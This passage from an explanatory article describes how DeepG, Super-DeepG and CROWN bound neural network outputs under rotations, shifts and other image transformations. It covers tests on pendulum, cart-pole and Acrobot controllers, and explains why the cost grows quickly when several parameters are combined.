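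3. CROWN passes these bounds through the controller, which gives a range of possible actions.
4. The equations of motion turn the ranges of positions and actions into a box that contains every possible next position and speed.

The program repeats the steps from the new box to predict further ahead. In the paper's example, the first arm can start at any angle between 45° and 50°, and the second at any angle between 10° and 13°. These two angles determine four transformation parameters: a rotation for the first arm, and a rotation and two shifts for the second.

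Estornell and colleagues tested controllers with six fully connected layers on colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At the largest size, computing bounds for the image took 4.32 seconds for a pendulum with one arm, 17.28 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart, and 26.20 seconds for Acrobot. These times exclude the controller and the equations of motion.

The boxes stayed informative for several time steps but grew with each one, most noticeably for Acrobot's second arm. DeepG also takes longer to bound wider ranges, so looking further ahead is slower and less precise. The method needs exact equations of motion and a scene that divides into known objects, which are available in a simulator but not from a camera in a street.

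### Ranges with several parameters

DeepG could handle combined changes from the start. The reviewers' summary from NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, describes it as apparently the first to verify non-trivial combinations of rotation, translation, scaling and shear. For these combinations, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and the same fitting and shifting still gives a sound result. However, the number of pieces grows in three places.

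Fitting is the least troublesome step. With d parameters, Super-DeepG tries every set of d + 1 samples, so ten samples give 45 candidates for one parameter and 252 for four. But a surface in four dimensions may need more than ten samples, and the evidence that ten are enough comes from rotating MNIST digits. With 100 samples, four parameters would give about 75 million candidates per pixel.

Calculating the shift takes more computation, because the program divides the whole box of parameter values into cells, and each added parameter multiplies the number of cells, just as it multiplies the number of tests in the covering argument. The MNIST rotation result used 250 parts per interval. Dividing three parameters as finely would give about 15.6 million cells, and dividing six, enough to describe any camera movement, would give about 2.4 × 10¹⁴. With fewer parts, the bounds are still sound but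 further from the true values, and each additional parameter adds its own allowance to the shift. DeepG avoids many of the cells by splitting selectively, though not in the worst case.

The network verifier must then run on every box of parameter values. Dividing rotations of up to 30° either way into 1° steps gave 60 intervals, and dividing shifts of up to one pixel on both axes into squares with sides of 0.2 pixels gave 100 squares. Verifying both changes together at the same fineness would take 6,000 boxes per digit. Wider boxes reduce the number but bring back the loose bounds that splitting was meant to remove.

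These difficulties limit the published experiments. Super-DeepG's only test with two parameters moved digits by at most one pixel on each axis, and Batten and colleagues verified rotation combined with shear only up to 2° and 2%. Durand and colleagues have formulas that cover all six camera movements at once, but their experiments varied one movement at a time.
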